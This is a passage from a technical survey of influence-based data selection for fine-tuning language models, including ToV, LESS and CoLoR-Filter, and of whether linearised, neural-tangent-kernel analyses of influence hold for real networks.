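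3. Compute every candidate's loss under both models and record how far it fell.
4. Discard the copy.

A candidate's score is its average fall over the L epochs. (The printed listing subtracts the losses in the opposite order, but the formula for text data has the right sign.)

Parallel ToV keeps the copy, so the effects of the validation steps build up. One run trains on the base set alone, while the other trains on the base set and then the validation set in every epoch. The score is again the average difference between the two models' losses on the candidate.

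The experiments used L = 4 and 32,768 candidates. Scoring the candidates took 262,144 forward passes, plus four epochs of training on 4,096 base examples and four on 1,024 validation examples.

Interleaved ToV and Parallel ToV approximate different scores. In Interleaved ToV, no base training happens between a validation step and the scoring, so nothing reverses the step's effect on the features that the base set determines. Jain and colleagues show that, for small ε and full-batch steps, the result is ε m_val times the unpropagated (TracIn) score. In the small example, that score ranks D above A in the long run. Parallel ToV carries each validation step through the later base training, as the linearised score S_lin does for a candidate's pushes.

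### Why the Parallel score has the same long-run limit

In the linear model, write Δ′_t for the first-order difference between Parallel ToV's two runs, per unit of ε. After each base step, the second run takes a step on the summed validation loss, so

Δ′_{t+1} = HΔ′_t + η Ψ_valᵀ r_val,t+1.

This is the recursion for a candidate with the validation set in the candidate's place. The fall in the candidate's loss at step s is r_s(i)⟨ψ_i, Δ′_s⟩ to first order. Averaging over steps and dividing by m_val, since S_lin uses the mean validation loss, gives the linearised Parallel score:

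(η / (L m_val)) Σ r_s(i) ⟨r_val,t+1, Ψ_val H^(s−1−t) ψ_i⟩, summed over 0 ≤ t < s ≤ L.

S_lin contains the same kind of product, but with the candidate's push before the validation measurement, whereas here the validation push comes first. We can move the power of H from one side of the inner product to the other because H is symmetric, and only the number of steps in between matters because H is constant. Late in training, the order of the two residuals doesn't matter either, because both have converged. The proof for S_lin therefore also works here, with the same L(L + 1)/2 pairs, and the two scores, each divided by L, tend to the same limit.

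They do differ along the way:

| Candidate | S_lin, 100 steps | Parallel, 100 steps | S_lin, 1,000 steps | Parallel, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14.1 | 12.9 | 104.1 | 102.5 |
| B | 48.5 | 48.5 | 408.4 | 408.0 |
| C | 36.5 | 37.6 | 306.3 | 307.5 |
| D | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

A large candidate residual early in training permanently shifts S_lin, and a large early validation residual does the same to the Parallel score. The resulting gaps stay bounded as the scores grow, so they vanish after division by L.

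For a neural network, the Hessian changes during training, so each step has its own matrix H_k. Reversing the roles then reverses the order in which these matrices multiply, which generally changes the product. Jain and colleagues expect the difference between the two scores to be small in several cases. They prove that it vanishes in the long run if training converges to a strict minimum, since both scores then tend to the classical influence function.

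### The symmetry fails at full convergence

The shared limit describes two linear approximations, not the real Parallel run. If ε is fixed at any small positive value and both runs train until they converge, the run with validation steps fits both the validation point and the base set, and ends at (1, 2, 1). The table compares the resulting fall in each candidate's loss with the true effect of adding that candidate, calculated earlier.

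| Candidate | Loss before | Loss after fitting the validation point | Fall | True reduction in validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| C | 4.5 | 2 | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| D | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The two values agree only for A. C does the most harm but has the highest swapped score, and D has a score of zero although adding it happens to help.

The add-one update explains the pattern. Fitting a single validation point z changes the prediction on candidate i by r_val k̃(z,i)/k̃(z,z), so the candidate's loss falls by

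r(i) r_val k̃(z,i)/k̃(z,z) − ½ [r_val k̃(z,i)/k̃(z,z)]².

For a candidate outside the span of the base features, the true effect is

r(i) r_val k̃(z,i)/k̃(i,i) − ½ [r(i) k̃(z,i)/k̃(i,i)]².

The first terms of the swapped score and the true effect differ only in the divisor. The swapped score divides by k̃(z,z), which is the same for every candidate, so its first term ranks candidates in the same order as the long-run limit. The true effect divides by each candidate's own k̃(i,i), so it gives A and B equal values.

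The second term lowers the true effect when fitting the candidate overshoots the validation target, but it lowers the swapped score when fitting the validation point overshoots the candidate's target. Inflating a candidate's target makes the first overshoot more likely and the second less likely. The swapped score therefore stays bounded, unlike S_lin, but the wrong target still raises C's score.

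A small ε delays these effects but does not prevent them. With ε = 0.1 and η = 0.2, the validation steps fit the free third parameter over roughly 1/(εη k̃(z,z)) = 50 steps. The linear approximation is accurate well before then and fails afterwards.

### Evidence from trained models

Ko and colleagues tested the symmetry by retraining. They removed a training example and measured the change in loss on a test example, then added the test example to the training set and measured the change in loss on the training example. For logistic regression with a penalty on the squared weights, the correlation between the two changes was 0.998 on MNIST and 0.967 on CIFAR-10. The rank correlations were lower, at 0.90 and 0.81.

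These models were trained close to convergence, but with the penalty the loss curves upwards in every direction, so it has none of the flat directions that caused the failures for B and C. Ko and colleagues also trained convolutional networks, using groups of examples with between 0% and 100% of their labels wrong. The correlation was 0.964 on MNIST and 0.855 on CIFAR-10. Such large differences in label quality should be easy to detect from either direction, so the result is weaker evidence about ordinary candidates.

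*Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (Isonuma and Titov, 2024) gives more direct evidence that the swap gets worse with longer training. Isonuma and Titov studied which of eight pretraining datasets made a small language model produce toxic text. They compared two ways of unlearning, which means training to raise the loss instead of lowering it. Unlearning each training dataset and measuring the test loss gave stable estimates as the number of epochs rose. With all 256 test examples in one batch, unlearning the test set and measuring the loss on each training dataset worked well for the first several epochs, then gradually got worse. With batches of one example, this swapped version did poorly throughout. Isonuma and Titov had predicted this from the first-order formula, in which the two directions agree exactly only for a single step on a single batch.

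### A version of the symmetry that is exact

Brandfonbrener, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CoLoR-Filter*, reach almost the same recipe as ToV from Bayes' rule. For a candidate x and validation data V,

log Pr(V | x) − log Pr(V) = log Pr(x | V) − log Pr(x).

Learning an example x raises the probability of the validation set V by the same factor as learning V raises the probability of x. This equality requires no step size or linear approximation, but its probabilities are averages over all parameter settings that the data allow. Brandfonbrener and colleagues make the method practical by replacing this average with a single trained model, which makes the symmetry no longer exact. They then score each candidate by how much its loss falls after the model is fine-tuned on the target data.

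The Gaussian-process reading of the small example shows what the replacement discards. Treat the base targets as exact, and give the candidate and validation targets noise with variance 0.1. The gain in log probability, in either direction, is

- A: 1.31
- B: 1.54
- C: −6.48
- D: 0

The full calculation shows that C is harmful. Given the validation target, it predicts about 2.9 for C with a standard deviation of 0.44, which makes C's target of 5 very unlikely. A single model fitted to the validation point predicts a similar value, 3, but gives no measure of uncertainty. It shows only that the prediction for C has moved closer to 5, from 2 to 3.

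The approximation can still be useful for choosing data in bulk. Brandfonbrener and colleagues used two models with 150 million parameters to select pretraining text for a model with 1.2 billion. The larger model matched a model trained on 25 billion randomly chosen tokens (pieces of text) with 25 times less data when the target was books, and 11 times less when the target was a set of multiple-choice tasks.

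### LESS, the main competitor

*LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) selects fine-tuning data by comparing gradients. It first trains a model for four epochs on a random 5% of the pool, using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. At each of the four checkpoints, it computes every candidate's gradient, adjusts it to match the update the Adam optimiser would make, and compresses it to 8,192 numbers by random projection. A candidate's score is the cosine similarity between this vector and the average validation gradient, weighted by the learning rate and summed over the checkpoints. If the validation set covers several subtasks, *LESS* takes the candidate's highest score across them.

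LESS is thus an unpropagated score computed from gradients scaled to unit length. Xia and colleagues scale them because short answers tend to have larger gradients, so plain inner products would favour short answers. In the linear model, a gradient is a residual times a feature vector, so scaling it to unit length keeps only the residual's sign and the feature vector's direction. At any checkpoint in the small example, the cosine similarity is 0.82 for A and C, 0.77 for B and 0.58 for D. Multiplying an example's features and target by 10 no longer changes its score, an improvement on the long-run limit, but the score still does not reveal that C's target is wrong.

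The language model Llama-2-7B scored 50.2 on a broad multiple-choice exam after training on the 5% of examples that LESS ranked highest. It scored 46.5 after training on a random 5% and 51.6 after training on the full pool. Computing the gradients for about 270,000 examples took 48 hours on one A100 GPU.

### The ToV experiments

Jain and colleagues compared ToV with LESS, random choice and maximum uncertainty, which scores candidates by how uncertain the base model's predictions are for their tokens. They tested the methods on instruction tuning, which trains a language model to follow written requests, and on named entity recognition. The first task used Llama-3-8B. The second used xlm-roberta-base, a smaller model that classified each token as part of a person's name or not.

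The pool had 36,864 examples, the base set 4,096 and the validation set 1,024. ToV trained on the validation set at a tenth of the base learning rate. Jain and colleagues selected between 1,024 and 8,192 examples, trained a new model on them and measured its loss on 10,000 test examples. Every final run used 1,024 batches of 16, so smaller selections went through more epochs. They repeated each experiment ten times with fresh samples.

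For text, ToV averages a score over the tokens of each answer. Jain and colleagues tried three scores for each token: the improvement in its log probability, the absolute change, and the improvement with any worsening counted as zero. The absolute change rewards a worse prediction as much as a better one, which the symmetry argument does not support. They also sorted the examples by length into ten groups and selected the same number from each, because short examples have noisier scores.

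The main results are for Interleaved ToV with 8,192 selected examples. In instruction tuning, it beat random choice and maximum uncertainty in all five set-ups, reducing test loss by at most about 10% relative to random choice. The gain was small when the whole pool came from the target dataset, where random choice should already do well. ToV also beat LESS in four of the set-ups. LESS was slightly better when the target was Slim Orca, a collection of instructions with model-written answers, and the pool contained only examples from two other collections, Alpaca GPT-4 and Alpaca GPT-3.5.

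In entity recognition, ToV gave the largest gains. Maximum uncertainty also beat random choice in most of the six set-ups, but LESS did not improve on it.

ToV was faster as well, on the same hardware:

| Task | Time, ToV | Time, LESS | Disk space, ToV | Disk space, LESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 2h 3m | 4h 5m | 1.84 GB | 4.9 GB |
| Entity recognition | 8m | 46m | 0.24 GB | 4.1 GB |

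Newer methods may have narrowed this gap. *LESSER* (Zhang, Wong and colleagues, 2026) replaces the full gradients in LESS with output-layer gradients, which can be computed from a forward pass. In instruction tuning, this made calculating the features 17.8 times faster, and the resulting models' scores differed from those of LESS by 1.3 points on average. The paper does not compare the method with ToV. *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues) avoids the validation run by putting validation examples in the model's prompt.

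### How far the experiments support the theory

The limit theorem concerns Parallel ToV, but the main results come from Interleaved ToV, which has no conditional kernel even in the linear model. Jain and colleagues found that Interleaved ToV was usually better in instruction tuning, while neither method was consistently better in entity recognition. They suggest that Parallel ToV's two runs drift too far apart for the first-order approximation to be accurate, especially in a large model. Parallel ToV's repeated validation steps may also overfit the validation set.

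The experiments also don't reach the long run. In the theory, one epoch is one full-batch step and L goes to infinity. In the experiments, L is 4, although each base epoch contains 256 small-batch steps. A score's success after four epochs might come from the early part of training, when even C helps in the small example.

The comparison with LESS is complicated by a difference in how examples were selected. Jain and colleagues filled half of each ToV selection with top-scoring candidates and drew the other half at random from the base set. For LESS, they followed the original procedure and took only the top-scoring examples. In a ToV selection of 8,192, the random half is the entire base set. Including base examples suits the ToV scores, which estimate the effect of adding a candidate to the base set, and it adds variety.

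Mixing in random examples improved ToV in three of five instruction-tuning set-ups and made it worse in the other two, and it helped more often than not in entity recognition. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) also found that LESS's original selection rule often did poorly, even with the same gradients. Taking the best remaining match for each validation example in turn tended to work better for small selections, and the advantage over random choice shrank as selections grew. Some of ToV's lead over LESS may therefore come from the selection rule rather than the scores. But Jain and colleagues tuned the learning rate for random choice, which probably put ToV at a disadvantage against that baseline.

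None of these tests checks the score of an individual example, since each measures the result of training on a thousand or more examples together. They also lack the simple baseline of training on the 1,024 validation examples themselves, alone or with the selected data. Xia and colleagues tried training directly on their validation data and found that it did much worse than LESS, but they had only 9 to 285 validation examples per task. The result could be different with 1,024, which is as many as in ToV's smallest selection.

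## Does the linear result describe fine-tuned neural networks?

A neural network's predictions are not linear in its weights, so the theorem applies to fine-tuning only if something makes them nearly so. Jain and colleagues argue that fine-tuning changes the weights of a pretrained network too little for the nonlinearity to matter. Near the starting weights θ_0, the prediction on an input x is

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ_0) + ∇f(x; θ_0)ᵀ(θ − θ_0),

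which is linear in the displacement θ − θ_0. This is the linear model of the earlier sections, with the gradient ∇f(x; θ_0) as the feature vector ψ(x) and the pretrained model's errors as the targets. The ordinary kernel of this model, the inner product of two gradients, is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). It is large for two inputs if a change in the weights that raises the prediction on one also raises it on the other.

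The number of features p is now the number of trainable weights, which is usually enormous but does not always exceed the number of targets. Jain and colleagues trained with LoRA, and for entity recognition the added matrices had rank 1. If LoRA was applied to two weight matrices in each of the model's 12 layers, a common choice, the added matrices held about 37,000 weights in total. Each word has its own label, so 4,096 sentences of ten words give about 41,000 targets. With fewer weights than targets, the base set may leave no direction free, and then no candidate's influence grows without limit.

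### What must hold for the limit to apply

Besides free directions, the theorem needs the following:

- The gradient features stay fixed during training.
- The loss is squared error.
- Every step uses the whole base set.
- The step size is constant.
- Training continues long after the model has fitted the base set.

The language-model experiments of Jain and colleagues used log-loss, batches of 16, a linear learning-rate schedule and four passes through the base set for scoring. Some of these departures from the linear regression setting are more serious than others.

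The use of small batches is the least important difference between fine-tuning and the linear setting. Every batch contains only base examples, so a step on it, like a full-batch step, does not change the null-space part of a push.

If the step size falls linearly from η to zero over a long run, the flat part of a candidate's effect still grows, but more and more slowly. Its average over the run is proportional to ηL/3 instead of ηL/2, so the limit for candidate A would be about 0.067 instead of 0.1, and the ranking of candidates stays the same.

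The length of training is a bigger problem, because four passes may end while the early transients still dominate the score.

With Adam, the features need rescaling. If the optimiser multiplied each weight's update by a fixed factor, we could multiply the matching feature by the square root of that factor and apply the theorem. The conditional kernel would depend on the optimiser as well as on the data. But Adam's factors change with the gradients during training, so this kernel is only approximate.

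### Cross-entropy

Language models train on cross-entropy, which has no minimum at finite weights if the model can classify every base example correctly, so the interpolating solution does not exist in that case. The weights keep growing, and the curvature of the loss shrinks as the predicted probabilities of the correct labels rise toward 1.

Suppose there is one base example, with a single feature equal to 1 and a positive label, and the model gives that label the probability 1/(1 + e^(−w)). Gradient descent makes w grow like log(ηt), and the curvature falls like 1/(ηt). A displacement of w at step s therefore shrinks to about s/t of its original size by step t. A displacement at step 100 still has about a tenth of its size at step 1,000, whereas under squared loss with η = 0.2 it would be negligible within a few dozen steps.

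A candidate with the same feature and a negative label also lies in the span of the base features, like D. Its pushes are almost constant in size, because the model assigns ever higher probability to the opposite label, and each push fades so slowly that together they add up to about ηt/2. On a validation point with a positive label, the shrinking slope of the loss cancels this growth. On one with a negative label, the linearised effect grows in proportion to time, even though the conditional kernel is zero. Under cross-entropy, the null space therefore no longer determines which candidates have growing influence.

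Cross-entropy also has the advantage that an inflated target like C's cannot raise a score indefinitely, because the error in a predicted probability cannot exceed 1. A wrong label still produces close to the largest possible error.

### Features that move and then settle

Multiplying trained weights together makes the gradient features change. A small network that agrees with the running example at the start is

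f(x) = θ₁x₁ + a(b₂x₂ + b₃x₃),

where a starts at 1 and the other weights at 0. At the start its gradients with respect to θ₁, b₂ and b₃ are the original three features, and its gradient with respect to a is zero. The linear approximation is therefore exactly the model that we have used so far.

Training on the two base examples with η = 0.2 leads to the same predictions as θ̂, since θ₁ tends to 1 and ab₂ to 2. But a rises from 1 to about 1.52 on the way. The gradient with respect to b₃ is ax₃, so the conditional kernel ends up a² ≈ 2.3 times as large as at the start:

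| Candidate | Limit of S_lin / L with starting features | Limit in the actual network |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.69 |
| D | 0 | 0 |

The formula keeps its form because the features eventually stop changing. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) splits the Hessian of a network's loss into a part built from gradients of the predictions and a remainder that multiplies the errors by second derivatives of the predictions. The remainder is small if the model is nearly linear or fits its training data almost perfectly. So for squared loss, the proof works without fixed features if the base run converges geometrically to an exact fit and the gradients are taken at the final weights. Computing the kernel at the pretrained weights may still give the wrong growth rate. Here all the free directions scale together, which preserves the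 ranking, but they may not in a larger network.

LoRA has the same structure. It replaces a weight matrix W₀ with W₀ + BA and starts B at zero. Changes to A have no first-order effect on the predictions until B becomes nonzero, so the features cannot stay exactly fixed. How much they change depends on how far B has to move from zero.

### Is fine-tuning close to linear?

In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested the approximation on 14 language tasks and extended the tangent kernel to Adam. They found that fine-tuning often behaved like a kernel method if a prompt turned the task into filling in a missing word, which the pretrained model could already do. By that standard, instruction tuning is a favourable case for ToV because it also trains the model to predict words. Entity recognition is less favourable because Jain and colleagues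 replaced the model's output layer with a new classifier.

The results of Malladi and colleagues also include cases where linear behaviour did not appear, as Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) point out in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*. They therefore add a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − θ_0‖² that keeps the weights near their pretrained values. For squared loss they bound the gap between the network's predictions and the linear model's after training time t by

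b (t − (1 − e^(−λt))/λ).

The constant b depends on the pretrained model's errors, on λ, and on how quickly the predictions and their gradients change with the weights. The bound grows in proportion to t in the long run, and like t² as λ tends to zero. Because it keeps growing, the bound does not justify using the approximation over unlimited training time, though real networks may drift less than it allows.

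A stronger penalty keeps the weights closer to their starting values. Sun and Valaee (2026), in *Extending Kernel Trick to Influence Functions*, trained a network with two hidden layers of 2,048 units to distinguish handwritten 3s from 8s, alongside its linear approximation. Over 4,000 epochs on 10,000 images, the network followed the approximation more closely as λ increased, but its test accuracy fell. They started from random weights, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about fine-tuning.

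The penalty that keeps a network linear creates a further difficulty for the theorem. It acts like weight decay, so the linearised score levels off instead of growing without limit. The score can still grow linearly after the model has fitted the base set and before the penalty takes effect. In the small example with λ = 0.01, this period runs from a few dozen steps to a few hundred.

Researchers disagree on how far the linear description extends to LoRA. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) uses this description to analyse security and states that networks remain in the NTK regime in practice, particularly in continued fine-tuning. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) notes that LoRA's behaviour outside that regime is harder to characterise and less studied.

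### Influence in very wide networks

A network can be nearly linear and still have poor influence estimates, because the classical formula fails in linear models too. In *Rethinking Influence Functions of Neural Networks in the Over-parameterized Regime*, Zhang and Zhang (2021) separated this problem from the effects of nonlinearity. They trained networks with one hidden layer on 5,000 images to tell 7s from 9s in MNIST or cars from planes in CIFAR-10, using squared loss, full-batch gradient descent and a penalty on the distance from the starting weights. They removed training images, retrained, and compared the change in test loss with the change predicted by the leave-one-out formula for the tangent kernel.

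| Hidden units | MNIST, correlation | MNIST, rank correlation | CIFAR-10, correlation | CIFAR-10, rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.977 | 0.934 | 0.968 | 0.858 |
| 20,000 | 0.980 | 0.953 | 0.981 | 0.867 |
| 40,000 | 0.987 | 0.957 | 0.990 | 0.915 |
| 80,000 | 0.996 | 0.973 | 0.996 | 0.961 |

The predictions become more accurate as width increases, consistent with the theory. Zhang and Zhang's guarantee requires a width at least on the order of n⁸, where n is the number of training examples. For 5,000 images, that is about 10³⁰, ignoring constants. The approximation evidently works at far smaller widths than the proof covers, at least in networks where only the first layer is trained.

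The classical influence function did much worse under weak regularisation. Zhang and Zhang prove that, apart from a term that is usually small, its relative error is at least

γ_min / (γ_min + λ),

where γ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix. As λ tends to zero, the error tends to 100%, because the formula uses the training residual where it should use the left-out residual. For the small example with λ = 0.1, the bound is 79%. The actual errors in the predicted change at the validation point are 84% for removing the first base example and 92% for the second.

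The classical estimates were also more accurate for images that resembled many others. As before, the explanation under the linear model is that such images have low leverage.

The rank correlations in these tests bear on ranking, but the tests concern removal from a finished, regularised model, so they don't test whether influence grows with training time. Zhang and Zhang did follow influence over time. They flipped 40% of the training labels and used the tangent kernel to find the most influential images for 1,000 test images at each stage of training. At first, most of the influential images were correctly labelled. The share of wrongly labelled ones rose as the model began to fit them, then declined. All of the influential images belonged to the training set, where an example's influence cannot grow without limit.

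### Why the estimates miss retraining

In 2022 Bae and co-authors, who later developed SOURCE, asked what influence estimates in ordinary neural networks measure if they do not match leave-one-out retraining. According to Hong and colleagues' summary of the analysis, the mismatch has five sources: where retraining starts, damping, incomplete training, the linear approximation, and errors in solving for the inverse Hessian.

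The starting point alone can account for the whole gap in an interpolating model. Suppose we remove the second base example from the small example and continue training from θ̂. The remaining example has no error, so the parameters don't change and the validation prediction stays at 3. Retraining from zero gives a prediction of 1. The classical influence is zero, which matches the effect of continued training but not of retraining.

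Bae and co-authors argued that practical estimates come closer to the solution of a different problem, which they called the proximal Bregman response function. It changes the weight on one example's loss while penalising changes to the current predictions and to the current weights. For a candidate in the linear model with squared loss, the problem is to choose the displacement δ that minimises

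½‖Ψδ‖² + (λ/2)‖δ‖² + ½ε(r(i) − ψ_iᵀδ)².

The derivative of the solution at ε = 0 is (ΨᵀΨ + λI)⁻¹ψ_i r(i), which is the displacement in the damped influence function. Damping is part of the problem being solved here, but it is a source of error when the goal is to predict the result of leave-one-out retraining. The analysis explains what the scores mean and does not address their growth or ranking.

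Hong and colleagues asked whether a more accurate Hessian improves influence scores even if the formula measures something other than the intended quantity. On 1,797 small images of digits, with networks simple enough for careful comparison, more accurate Hessian approximations consistently gave better scores. The experiments tested the quality of scores for a trained model, not their long-run growth.

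### A matrix of examples instead of a matrix of weights

The classical formula requires inverting a matrix with one row per weight. Sun and Valaee derive an equivalent form that uses the tangent kernel between examples. In a linearised model with a penalty on distance from the starting weights, the change in weights from training is a linear combination of the training examples' gradients. Removing examples changes only the coefficients, so the calculation doesn't have to use the full set of weights.

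We also know part of the answer in advance, because a removed example's coefficient must become zero. In the small case without a penalty, the coefficients are −1 and 2. If we remove the second example, its coefficient becomes 0 and we only have to solve for the first, which becomes 1. Removing more examples leaves fewer coefficients to solve for.

Sun and Valaee tested the method on linearised networks trained on 2,000 images from MNIST or CIFAR-10, removing between 10% and 90% of the data or of one class. It was faster than the standard form at every proportion and about as close to the retrained model. Because the method needs only kernel values, it also works for infinitely wide networks. There, it accurately predicted the effect on ten test images of removing half the data.

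The kernel matrix has one row for each output on each example, which is a serious limitation for language models. Llama-3-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a base set of 4,096 examples would need over 500 million rows even if every answer were one token long. The method also requires a nearly linear model and a positive λ. It makes removal effects easier to compute, but it doesn't address how influence grows with training time or whether rankings are reliable.

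### When approximate scores preserve the ranking

People who select data often need only the ranking of training examples by influence. In *Imperfect Influence, Preserved Rankings*, Tong, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) study when TRAK, a widely used method, preserves this ranking despite making three approximations. TRAK replaces the trained network with a linear model around its final weights, compresses the gradients by random projection, and uses a leave-one-out formula with a leverage correction.

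Their theorems compare two extreme cases. In one, the test point is the training example itself, and in the other it is independent of the training data. Let n be the number of training examples and ‖β‖ the norm of the true parameter vector, assumed large. The true influence is of order ‖β‖²/n in the first case, up to logarithmic factors, and at most about ‖β‖/n in the second. In both cases, the error from linearising the model can be as large as the influence itself, but the linearised influence stays large in the first case and small in the second, so the method can still separate highly influential examples from irrelevant ones. The leave-one-out formula adds little error. Projection can destroy the separation unless the number of compressed dimensions is much larger than the number of parameters divided by ‖β‖².

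On CIFAR-10, the linearised influence had a correlation of 0.916 with the true influence. Its lists of the most influential examples shared an average of 68% to 78% of their members with the true lists, depending on list length. The exact order was much less reliable. The top example was correct for 68 of 100 test images, but the top five were never all in the right order.

This evidence is directly relevant to ranking, but it does not cover the overparameterised setting. Tong and colleagues used a classifier with 1,728 parameters and 50,000 training images, and their theory assumes a well-conditioned Hessian, which rules out flat directions. The evidence also does not settle how to compare two examples that both matter, such as A and B, which have unequal scores but the same final effect. Tong and colleagues do not address growth with training time.

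### Do the highest-ranked examples contain what the model learned?

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, ran a more direct test. They trained GPT-2-type language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, and trained others without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact. When only the model trained with those sentences could handle a test item, they checked whether influence scores ranked the sentences highly. To isolate the construction or fact, they ranked training sentences by the difference between each sentence's influence on a correct test sentence and its influence on a nearly identical incorrect one.

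Removal clearly affected some constructions. At 5.6 billion tokens, it lowered accuracy from 86% to 54% on words such as "anymore" that normally need a negative context. Removing the sentences that supported facts lowered accuracy by less than four percentage points, so there were fewer facts to test the scores on.

For the largest models, the table gives the highest share of relevant sentences among the top ten that any of three influence methods reached:

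| Property | Relevant sentences in the top ten |
|---|---|
| "There are" with quantifiers such as "few" | up to 86% |
| Questions with restricted word order; words that need a negative context | up to 51% |
| Reflexives such as "himself" | up to 30% |
| Facts, mixed public-domain and openly licensed text | up to 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | up to 26% |

A simple keyword search found relevant sentences for reflexives every time. Many of the other highly ranked sentences were related to the test item but did not contain the target property. For facts from Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, and 19% mentioned both. Some were fragments with little more than a place name and a date. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the high ranking of these fragments to scaling gradients to unit length, which gives one mention more weight in a short sentence.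 Xia and colleagues scale gradients the same way in LESS.

The ranking of the methods fits the linear analysis. Plain gradient similarity, which makes no correction for curvature, was consistently the weakest. K-FAC, which approximates the Hessian layer by layer, was best on all four grammatical constructions, and TrackStar, which corrects for correlations between gradients, was best on facts. In the linear model, too, uncorrected inner products overstate an example's influence on features that the rest of the data already determines. The match is only approximate, however, because these models had far fewer weights than training tokens.

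Sindlinger and colleagues' study provides evidence about ranking, but they measured whether the top-ranked sentences are relevant, not how much each one changes the loss. They did not examine whether it matters when the model sees an example during training, so their results don't test whether influence grows with training time.
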